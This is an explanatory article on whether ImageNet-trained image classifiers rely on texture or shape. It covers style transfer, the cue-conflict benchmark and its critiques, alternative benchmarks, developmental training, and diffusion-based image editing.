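Style transfer changes every pixel of a picture, so it leaves no seam like the one around a pasted object. It redraws one image with the texture statistics of another. Researchers can use it to give a cat the skin of an elephant, then see whether a classifier labels the result "cat" or "elephant". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested a standard ResNet-50 on such a cue-conflict image. It assigned probabilities of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". All other classes, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining 0.1% or so. A close-up of elephant skin, with no outline of an animal, produced the same three labels in the same order.

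### From noise to a stylised image

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a trained classifier to do the redrawing. Theirs was VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers. Each layer has a number of channels, one per filter, and a channel records how strongly its filter responds at every position in the image. The network itself never changes during the procedure:

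1. Run the photograph that supplies the shape through the network and store its responses, P, at one fairly deep layer.
2. Run the image that supplies the texture through the network and store a summary of its responses, the Gram matrix A, at each of five layers from shallow to deep.
3. Fill a new image with random noise and run it through the network too. Measure how far its responses F are from P (the content loss) and how far its Gram matrices G are from A (the style loss).
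4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a weighted sum of the two losses, adjust all the pixels so that the sum falls, and measure again. Repeat until the sum stops falling.

The content loss compares the two sets of responses position by position:

L_content = ½ Σ (F_ik − P_ik)²

F_ik is the response of channel i at position k. This loss is small only when the new image produces similar responses in the same places as the photograph, so minimizing it preserves the layout.

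The Gram matrix has one row and one column per channel. To get the entry for channels i and j, multiply their responses at each position and add up the products:

G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

Take a layer with two channels and two positions, where the first channel has the values (1, 2) and the second has (0, 1). The entries are

G₁₁ = 1×1 + 2×2 = 5
G₁₂ = G₂₁ = 1×0 + 2×1 = 2
G₂₂ = 0×0 + 1×1 = 1

Swapping the two positions gives (2, 1) and (1, 0). The same products are summed in a different order, so the entries are still 5, 2, 2 and 1. The style loss between the two arrangements is zero, while the content loss is ½(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. If only the first channel is reversed, the off-diagonal entries fall from 2 to 1, because the two channels no longer respond most strongly at the same position. The matrix therefore discards where patterns occur but records which ones occur together, which is a fair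 description of texture.

For a layer with N channels and M positions, the style loss is Σ (G_ij − A_ij)² / (4N²M²), and Gatys and colleagues averaged it over the five layers. The total is

L_total = α L_content + β L_style

The ratio α/β sets the balance between content and style. Gatys and colleagues used values between 0.0005 and 0.005 for most of their published pictures. At 0.0001 hardly anything of the photograph remained, and at 0.1 the new style was faint. Usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly, and Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that the two can't be completely separated. The results sometimes contain low-level noise that resembles the network's filters.

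The Gram matrix discards less layout than the two-position example suggests. Filters in deeper layers respond to larger areas, so the arrangement inside such an area can survive. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) generated textures by matching Gram matrices alone. Matching more layers preserved larger pieces of a photograph. A little of the global layout also survived. One source image had a yellow box near the bottom left corner, and so did the textures made from it. Gatys et al. traced this to features that respond only along the image border, possibly because the network pads its edges with zeros.

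Gatys and colleagues also reported that the method fails when random filters replace VGG's trained ones. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) showed that random filters in a shallow network reproduced textures well, so training is evidently not essential for a Gram matrix to capture texture.

### Building the cue-conflict set

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to find out whether convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes over successive layers, or rely mostly on local texture. Some evidence already suggested that texture could be enough. In the 2015 experiments, a linear classifier that received only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer had the correct label among its top five for 87.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 88.6% for the full network. However, filters in that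 layer respond to a large part of the image, so the "texture" they capture may include most of an object. BagNets are a clearer test because they collect evidence from small squares without using the squares' arrangement. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70.0% on the same measure.

The test uses 16 everyday categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten pictures that each show one object on a white background, and three texture images, which makes 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. The animal textures are skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects are pictures crowded with copies, such as many bottles side by side. They replaced any source image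 that one of their four networks misclassified, because a network that can't recognise a texture on its own won't choose that texture's category over the shape's.

These sources allow 7,680 pairings, but Geirhos and colleagues made only 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, so that one person could see the whole set in a 47-minute session. The analysis leaves out the 80 images in which the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle repainted with bicycles, which is why *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) counts 1,200 images. The copy distributed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, includes these 80, so anyone who uses it has to remove them before computing the score.

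The networks also have to answer in the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet to assign ImageNet classes to them, so "tabby cat" counts as "cat" and "black swan" as "bird". Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including "indri", belong to none of the 16, and the benchmark ignores them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network whose three highest-scoring labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If rabbits are not on the restricted list, the benchmark records its answer as "cat".

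### People and networks on the same pictures

Ten people took the cue-conflict test. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text gives 300, but only 200 fits the trial length in the appendix). A screen of noise followed, to limit further visual processing and make the comparison with the networks fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were asked which object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture.

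If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, the score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 560, and another category for 400. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 560) = 30%, which leaves out the 400 other answers. Kim and colleagues object that excluding such answers hides how well a network recognises either cue.

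| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks favoured texture, but by very different amounts. AlexNet, the oldest, came closest to an even split, and VGG-16 favoured texture most. The way the stimuli were made may partly explain VGG-16's result. Style transfer adjusts the pixels until VGG-19, a closely related network, responds to the new texture as it does to the original, so the texture may be an unusually strong cue for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues also found a preference for texture in three other ImageNet networks, one very deep, one very wide and one very compact, and in a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

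The human result hardly depends on the instructions. A second group of ten, told to ignore texture and answer by shape, gave almost the same answers as the first. A third group, told to ignore shape, still showed a substantial shape bias.

### Silhouettes, edges and filled outlines

Geirhos and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, removing one cue to see whether the other was enough. People and networks recognised almost all of the original objects and textures, although the way the researchers chose the source images guaranteed this for the networks. Turning the objects grey made no difference. When the researchers filled the outlines with black, the networks became much less accurate than people, and the gap was wider still for drawings that showed only the edges.

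These results fit the texture account, but as with grey squares, the networks may have failed because the pictures were unlike their training photographs. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues chose stylised images for the main test. These have richer, more natural statistics and contain both cues, so the test measures which one the networks follow. If unfamiliarity makes both cues equally hard to recognise, the ratio stays the same, but if stylisation damages shapes more than textures, the ratio falls for a reason unrelated to preference. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

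Geirhos and colleagues also tried a version without style transfer, in which they cut rotated textures into the shape of an object's silhouette and showed the results to 32 people. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are not clearly distinct in them. Even so, the difference indicates that the size of the bias depends partly on how an experimenter combines the two cues.

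### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If networks rely on texture because it works on ordinary photographs, making texture useless during training should force them to use something else. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, a style transfer method much faster than the 2016 algorithm used for the test images. The 2016 algorithm could take up to an hour for an image of about 512 by 512 pixels, and at that rate 1.3 million photographs would take one graphics processor almost 150 years. Using a different method also meant that the training images didn't share the exact artifacts of the test images.

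These are the top-five accuracies, with the training set first and the test set second:

| Network | ImageNet, ImageNet | ImageNet, Stylized | Stylized, Stylized | Stylized, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The BagNet results show that stylising the images removed most of the useful local texture. A BagNet that sees only 9-by-9-pixel squares reached just 10.0% accuracy when trained and tested on stylised images, while ResNet-50, which can combine information across the whole image, reached 79.0%. The 16.4% in the second column is harder to interpret, because either reliance on texture or unfamiliarity with painted images would lower it.

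Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Familiarity with stylised images might explain part of this increase, even though the training and test images were made with different style-transfer algorithms. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the retrained network also classified by shape more often than the standard one on the filled silhouettes, which involve no style transfer.

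Geirhos and colleagues write that features learned on Stylized-ImageNet transfer very well to ordinary photographs, citing the 82.6% accuracy reached without further training on ImageNet. According to their appendix, however, they began the Stylized-ImageNet training with networks already trained on ImageNet, so some of that accuracy may be left over from the earlier training.

The paper's title also promises that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The evidence for this is mixed. The table gives top-one accuracy on ImageNet, the score of an object detector built on each network, and the average error on 15 kinds of image corruption, where lower is better:

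| Training images | Accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with a shape bias of 81%, in the second row, did no better than the standard one on any of these measures. It did better under noise, but its error was higher under brightness changes (79.0, against 56.6 for the standard network) and zoom blur (90.9, against 79.9). On a separate set of distortions, it did better than the standard network on almost everything except blur. The improvements in the table came from training on both kinds of image, so they could be due to more varied training data rather than a change in shape bias.

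### Scores since 2021

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) included the cue-conflict images as one of 17 test sets in a toolbox for comparing new models with recorded human answers. Kim and colleagues criticize the test but still call it the de facto standard for measuring preferences between shape and texture. They report a texture preference of 0.77 for an ImageNet ResNet-50, almost the same as in 2018.

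Some later models score far higher. The leaderboard *Object Recognition on shape bias* lists these results, all from papers published in 2023:

| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Imagen | 98.7% |
| Stable Diffusion | 92.7% |
| Parti | 91.7% |
| ViT-22B, two versions | 86.4% and 83.8% |

The first three are text-to-image generators that researchers turned into classifiers, and ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Imagen scores above the human average of 95.9%. Kim and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They added a linear classifier to each frozen network. All three versions of DINOv2 had a statistically significant preference for shape on the cue-conflict images, but only one of the three OpenCLIP models did.

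The methods behind the test are also still in use. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (April 2026) generates textures by matching Gram matrices. *The Shape of Events* (September 2026) tests nine ResNet-34 models, including one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, with the 16-category protocol and includes human scores for reference.

### A developmental visual diet

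The most striking recent increase in ordinary classifiers' shape bias came from training them on images that get sharper over time. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, July 2025) collected decades of measurements of how sight develops up to age 25 and used them to filter training images. Training starts with images as a newborn might see them, and the simulated age rises by one to four months with each pass through the training set.

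Each image goes through three filters. The first blurs it. On an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur of about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision. The second splits the image into wave patterns of different widths and deletes those whose power is below a threshold, which falls as contrast sensitivity matures. The third mixes the colour image with a grey copy:

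I_t = (1 − S_t) I_grey + S_t I_colour

Here S_t is colour sensitivity at age t, from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult. At S_t = 0.25, the result is three parts grey to one part colour. All the tests use unfiltered images.

Lu and colleagues searched over the settings and chose three versions: DVD-P for accuracy, DVD-S for shape bias, and DVD-B as a compromise. They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. DVD-P raised both, to 0.70 and 65.03%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S reached 0.90, the bottom of the 0.90 to 0.97 range that Lu and colleagues give for people, and scored 0.94 on a smaller version of ecoset. The DVD-B filters also increased shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. Most of the figures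 come from a single training run per model, so small differences between them mean little.

Lu and colleagues describe this as the strongest reliance on shape reported to date. It was the highest score among the models they tested, but Imagen's 98.7% on the leaderboard is higher and almost two years older. More interestingly, a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images scored higher than a transformer with 22 billion parameters.

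The contrast filter had the largest effect. Alone, it raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41 and blur with colour to 0.44. All three together gave 0.85. Lu and colleagues explain that strong wave patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, whereas weak ones carry texture, so the contrast filter removes much of the texture early in training. It therefore serves a similar purpose to Stylized-ImageNet without training the network on stylised pictures. Deleting the weak patterns leaves visible artifacts, so they repeated the training with smoother filters and got consistent results. To test whether order mattered, they also trained a network with the same filter strengths in random order. The network trained in developmental order chose shapes more often, particularly in the middle and later stages of training.

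They then tested the networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a natural scene are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.71% of them and DVD-S in 36.21%. DVD-P, their most accurate version, identified 16.43%. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images identified only 14.32%, although it was among the most shape-biased models on the cue-conflict test. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high score on that test does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape.

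## What stylised images fail to control

When style transfer applies elephant-skin texture to a photo of a cat, it also covers the background, so the texture fills the frame while the cat's outline takes up only part of it. A classifier that labels the image "elephant" may be biased towards texture, or it may rely on whichever cue takes up more of the image.

### More texture than shape

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this on the original cue-conflict images with a standard ResNet-50. They turned the background white and then faded the textured background back in. The network's texture bias rose in a straight line as the background returned. In other versions they put a landscape behind the object, or shrank the object on the white background:

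| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The last two columns show the bias multiplied by the share of images that the network classified by either cue. Every row uses the same network, so changing only the test images can move its shape bias from 21% to 89%.

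A white background removes texture but also makes the outline stand out, as Wolff and Wolff acknowledge. The landscape version is a partial check on this because it gives the object busy surroundings again, and the network still chose shape more often than texture. But a landscape can add evidence of its own, such as sky behind an airplane.

Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial images, where they could set the size of each cue. Each class had two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and the test images combined features from different classes. The networks favoured whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. When the researchers swapped the features' sizes, the preferences reversed. This is good evidence that networks have no built-in bias towards texture, but weak evidence about what a network learns from ImageNet,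 which was the subject of the original claim.

It is also unclear what equal amounts of shape and texture would be. Halving an object's width and height halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured surface. No size is obviously neutral, so a shape bias of 50% has no special meaning.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, got a similar result with a test modelled on experiments with children. In those experiments, a child sees an object with a made-up name and then picks which of two other objects has the same name. One matches the first object's shape and the other matches its texture. To test a network, they compared the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before its final layer, and counted the image with the more similar list as its choice. On the original images,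 a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time. On white backgrounds it slightly favoured shape, and the vision transformers chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials.

An untrained ResNet-50 also favoured shape in this test. The object and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels could have produced this preference. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, every model still chose shape more than half the time.

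In their last experiment, they filled 16 unfamiliar silhouettes with patches of 16 textures. Shape choices were less common, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a texture bias with filled silhouettes, though a weaker one. So removing the background doesn't always reverse the result. Wolff and Wolff suggest that a silhouette loses the contours inside an object, such as those of a cat's eyes, but style transfer partly keeps them. Tartaglini and colleagues add that a piece cut from another photograph can contain recognisable parts of the other object.

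The background affects shape bias in many networks. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, masked the background for 86 models and found consistent and substantial increases in shape bias, measured with a version of the score that adjusts for accuracy. The increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised images. Editing the test images can therefore also produce a change that looks like a network learning to use shape.

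None of this explains why people answered so differently. They saw the same textured backgrounds and still chose shape 95.9% of the time. Tartaglini and colleagues, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suspect that the answer screen influenced people's choices, because participants clicked on icons showing each category's outline. The group that Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore shape still leaned towards it, but the icons could have influenced that group too. Even so, the icons seem unlikely to account for most of a gap of more than 70 points.

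### Shapes inside the textures

The "texture" in a cue-conflict image often includes some shape, most obviously when it comes from a picture of many small bottles. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of chairs, and argue that such textures preserve contours, colour and parts of the silhouette. A network that classifies this image as "chair" may therefore have recognised the shape of part of a chair.

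Stylisation can also damage the shape it is supposed to preserve. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a keyboard given elephant skin is no longer recognisable as a keyboard. To look for both problems, they ranked the classes by how accurately networks recognised them in stylised images, and did the same for plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If stylisation kept shapes intact, a class that is easy to recognise as a silhouette should also be easy as a stylised shape. The ranking for stylised shapes mostly followed the one for edge drawings, not silhouettes, and the ranking for stylised textures was also somewhat correlated with those for the shape images.

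This correlation fits the leakage account but is weak evidence for it, because there are only 16 classes and the correlation could have another cause. For example, if networks tend to output "clock" when their confidence is low, accuracy on clocks will be high in every set of images.

Their study of people is more direct. It had 88 participants, of whom 22 labelled both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images and 66 labelled the images in Kim and colleagues' own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

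κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of participant pairs that give an image the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Images | Cue | Agreement (κ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | Shape | 0.73 | 78% |
| Cue-conflict | Texture | 0.29 | 42% |
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 0.98 | 99% |
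| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 0.80 | 87% |

If the 16 labels were used equally often, chance agreement would be about 6%, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that only about a third of pairs agreed on the texture. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cue-conflict images, because participants who saw them had to name two things in a picture where each cue interferes with the other. A REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue and belongs to one of ten classes for that cue.

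Given the low accuracy for texture, people's shape bias of 95.9% may be partly due to their not being able to tell what the texture was. But that probably doesn't explain all of it. If people had chosen each cue in proportion to how well they could name it, their shape bias would have been about 78 / (78 + 42) = 65%.

It also gives the original finding some unexpected support. The ResNet-50 that Wolff and Wolff tested gave the texture's category for 52% of the original images without being told to, whereas people who were asked for that category gave it for only 42%. The groups and procedures differ, so the ten-point gap means little, but the network evidently responds to something in these textures that many people don't recognise. It might be surface pattern or small pieces of shape, and the images don't provide enough evidence to tell which.

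### What the shape bias score hides

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how accurate a network is. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first recognises hardly anything.

When Wolff and Wolff shrank the object from 50% to 25% of its original size, the share of images that the network classified by shape fell from 50% to 38%. Shape bias still rose slightly, from 87.7% to 89.1%, because the share classified by texture fell by a larger proportion. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets in steps from 32 bits to 2, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose.

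Restricting the answers to 16 categories hides failures too, because the test ignores a wrong first choice that isn't on the list. Kim and colleagues report these average accuracies for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet:

| Images | Labels allowed | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | All | 4% | 21% |
| Cue-conflict | Restricted | 20% | 30% |
| REFINED-BIAS | All | 46% | 63% |

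An accuracy of 4% means these networks almost never name the shape when they can use any label. The jump in the second row is harder to interpret, because shape and texture accuracies of 20% and 30% imply a shape bias of 40%, while the scores Kim and colleagues list for 14 such networks average about 20%. In that list, restricting the labels changes each network's shape bias by at most 6.4 points, and ResNet-50 moves only from 19% to 22%. Restricting the labels makes networks look more competent than they are, but it doesn't explain why they appear to prefer texture.

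The comparison with REFINED-BIAS in the last row is also uneven. Each cue-conflict image has two correct answers but the network can give only one, so its shape and texture accuracies on these images can't add up to more than 100%. On REFINED-BIAS, both accuracies could reach 100%.

Kim and colleagues replace accuracy with the mean reciprocal rank. For each image, they sort all the labels by logit and find the position r of the correct one. They then average 1/r over the images, and call the result shape sensitivity for shape images and texture sensitivity for texture images. If the correct label comes 1st, 2nd, 5th and 100th on four shape images, the shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01) / 4 ≈ 0.43. A network that ranks the correct label 1st once and 100th three times has the same accuracy, 25%, but a shape sensitivity of 0.26.

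They then define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This ratio has the same weakness as the old one, because sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same preference as 0.8 and 0.2. The real improvement is that they report the two sensitivities separately, which would also have helped the cue-conflict test.

### One cue per image

REFINED-BIAS has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. To make a shape image, a program cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. No image combines two cues, so shape and texture never indicate different classes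 in the same image.

On these images, a standard ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), whereas on the cue-conflict images it has a texture bias of 78%. The benchmark also shows differences between models that the older cue-conflict test does not. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, including mixtures of training images and much longer training, scores 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture. It recognises both cues better than the standard model, but its shape bias on the cue-conflict images is almost the same, at 21% compared with 22%.

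An hourglass is easy to recognise from its outline and a strawberry from its surface, so the benchmark measures whether a network can use each cue where that cue works best, but not which cue it uses for a cat, which has both a familiar shape and familiar fur. The even split for ResNet-50 also depends on which classes Kim and colleagues picked. Ten slightly easier shapes would have made the same network look shape-biased. Comparisons between networks are more reliable than one network's split, as they are on the cue-conflict images.

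Kim and colleagues tested how much the selection of classes matters, using ResNet-50s trained in four ways that they expected to increase shape preference. On REFINED-BIAS, all four showed a significant increase. When they used classes without a dominant cue, none of the four increases was significant. They conclude that a reliable benchmark needs distinctive classes. But many of the things people want to classify aren't distinctive in this way, and the benchmark doesn't give a clear result for them.

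The researchers also based the expected results on their own judgement of what each training method should do. For example, they expected no effect from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input. Cue-conflict images show a large rise in shape bias after such training, and the researchers count this as a fault in the images. They may well be right, because shape sensitivity did not improve, but agreement with expectations is weak validation for a test meant to find out what networks do.

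### Suppressing a cue

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts altogether by weakening one cue in an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and edited them in four ways:

- Cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape.
- Shuffle a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts.
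- Smooth the surfaces with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so keeps most edges.
- Turn the photograph grey.

Twenty people did the same task as the networks, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unedited photographs:

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
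| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy on images without fine texture, but barely a quarter when the local shapes were broken up. However, networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

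However, the edits are not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A network would seem to rely more on shape if the experiment removed more of it, which is the reverse of the complaint about cue-conflict images. The 800 photographs may also understate the role of texture, because a ResNet-50 classified most of them with high confidence. Across all of ImageNet's classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more, but a 38% loss is substantial when about half of the texture remains.

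Shuffling also adds hard lines where the pieces meet. To their credit, Burgert and colleagues made a sham edit to measure this. They copied the lines from a shuffled photograph onto the intact one and tested the networks again:

| | 4 by 4, lines only | 4 by 4, shuffled | 8 by 8, lines only | 8 by 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
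| ConvNeXt V2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly infer that the lines alone don't explain the results. But on the 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone accounted for 46 of the 93 points lost by the basic ResNet-50, and only 9 of the 65 lost by ConvNeXt V2. Some of the newer networks' advantage in the shuffle test therefore comes from tolerating grid lines rather than using shape better. The copied lines also interrupt contours a little, so the sham control may slightly overstate the artifact. Burgert and colleagues report no such control for the 6 by 6 grid, on which their main conclusion depends.

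Kim and colleagues object that this method doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. The first objection is fair, given how much texture the filter leaves. The second is less convincing, because each ratio is relative to the network's own accuracy on unedited photographs, and Burgert and colleagues report those accuracies, which are above 90% for all the networks in the table. Kim and colleagues also ran the suppression test on their ResNet-50s and didn't find the increases in shape preference they expected, but this is evidence against the test only if their expectations were right.

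### What remains of the texture claim

The 78% texture bias was measured on one network with one set of images, and a white background is enough to reverse the preference, so the figure is not a property of ResNet-50. "Texture" may also be the wrong word, because the stylised textures contain pieces of shape and the shuffling results suggest that contours within small regions matter a great deal.

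A narrower claim, about whether networks assemble parts into whole shapes, has held up better. Geirhos and colleagues began with that question, and Doshi and colleagues tested it without setting shape against texture. They used a diffusion model to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network passes only if it labels both pictures correctly, so a network that ignored the arrangement would always fail because it would give both the same label.

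There are 72 pairs and nine animals, so guessing would get about one pair right. These are the results for four models:

| Model | Pairs correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 17 | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 56 | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 makes some use of arrangement, but not much. Its low score could partly reflect trouble with painted animals, so it also helps to compare how the network represents the images. In its last layer, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more alike than two wolves made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, the two wolves were more alike. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two ViT-B/16 models in the table have similar ImageNet accuracy but very different scores.

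Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias a lot but hardly changed performance on these pairs. On REFINED-BIAS, by contrast, a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images has a shape sensitivity of 0.73, up from 0.56. The two results are compatible if a network trained on stylised images learns to recognise contours and parts but not how the parts fit together. That would also explain why such a network did poorly on the large hidden shapes in IllusionBench.

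The difference also shows up outside these puzzles, in ImageNet-9. Across the 86 models, the anagram score correlated at 0.76 with a measure of reliance on the object over the background, while shape bias correlated with that measure at only 0.32.

The evidence supports part of the texture claim. Conventionally trained ImageNet networks recognise objects largely from local patterns, including both textures and contours, and use the overall arrangement of those patterns much less than people do. The evidence is good for ResNet-50 and BagNets, but it does not extend to convolutional networks in general, because modern training narrows the gap with people. It also does not extend to the best recent transformers, some of which approach human scores on the anagrams.

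## Edits made by generative models

The edits described so far leave traces such as hard borders and mismatched light. A generative model can instead paint the new part of a picture to fit the rest. Most recent studies use diffusion models, and the damage from the editing process itself can be small. The sham edit that Li and colleagues made for *ImageNet-E* lowered the accuracy of the 14 ordinarily trained classifiers in their main comparison by 0.69 to 2.11 points. The harder problem is that the model also fills in details nobody specified.

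### How a diffusion model edits a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so the photograph gradually disappears. A network receives x_t and learns to predict the noise ε. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, a_t is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the estimate of the clean pixel is (0.18 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.525. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

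The *ImageNet-E* tool repaints a background by adding a mask to this process. It starts from a partly noised copy of the photograph and repeats three operations:

1. Remove a little noise from the whole picture.
2. Take the original photograph and add the amount of noise that belongs to this step.
3. Copy the object from the noised original into the picture, using the mask.

The object is in place while the background is still mostly noise, and the network generates the background around it. The border then goes through many more denoising steps, each of which makes it look more like part of a photograph. Light, shadow and focus usually agree in the network's training images, so it tends to generate surroundings that match the object. When it generates a background with the wrong lighting, the mismatch remains because the object's own pixels don't change.

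Li and colleagues measured how much diffusion improved on plain cutting and pasting for resizing objects. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's representations of two image collections. Lower values mean the collections are more similar. The distance was 50.64 with cutting and pasting and 32.59 with diffusion.

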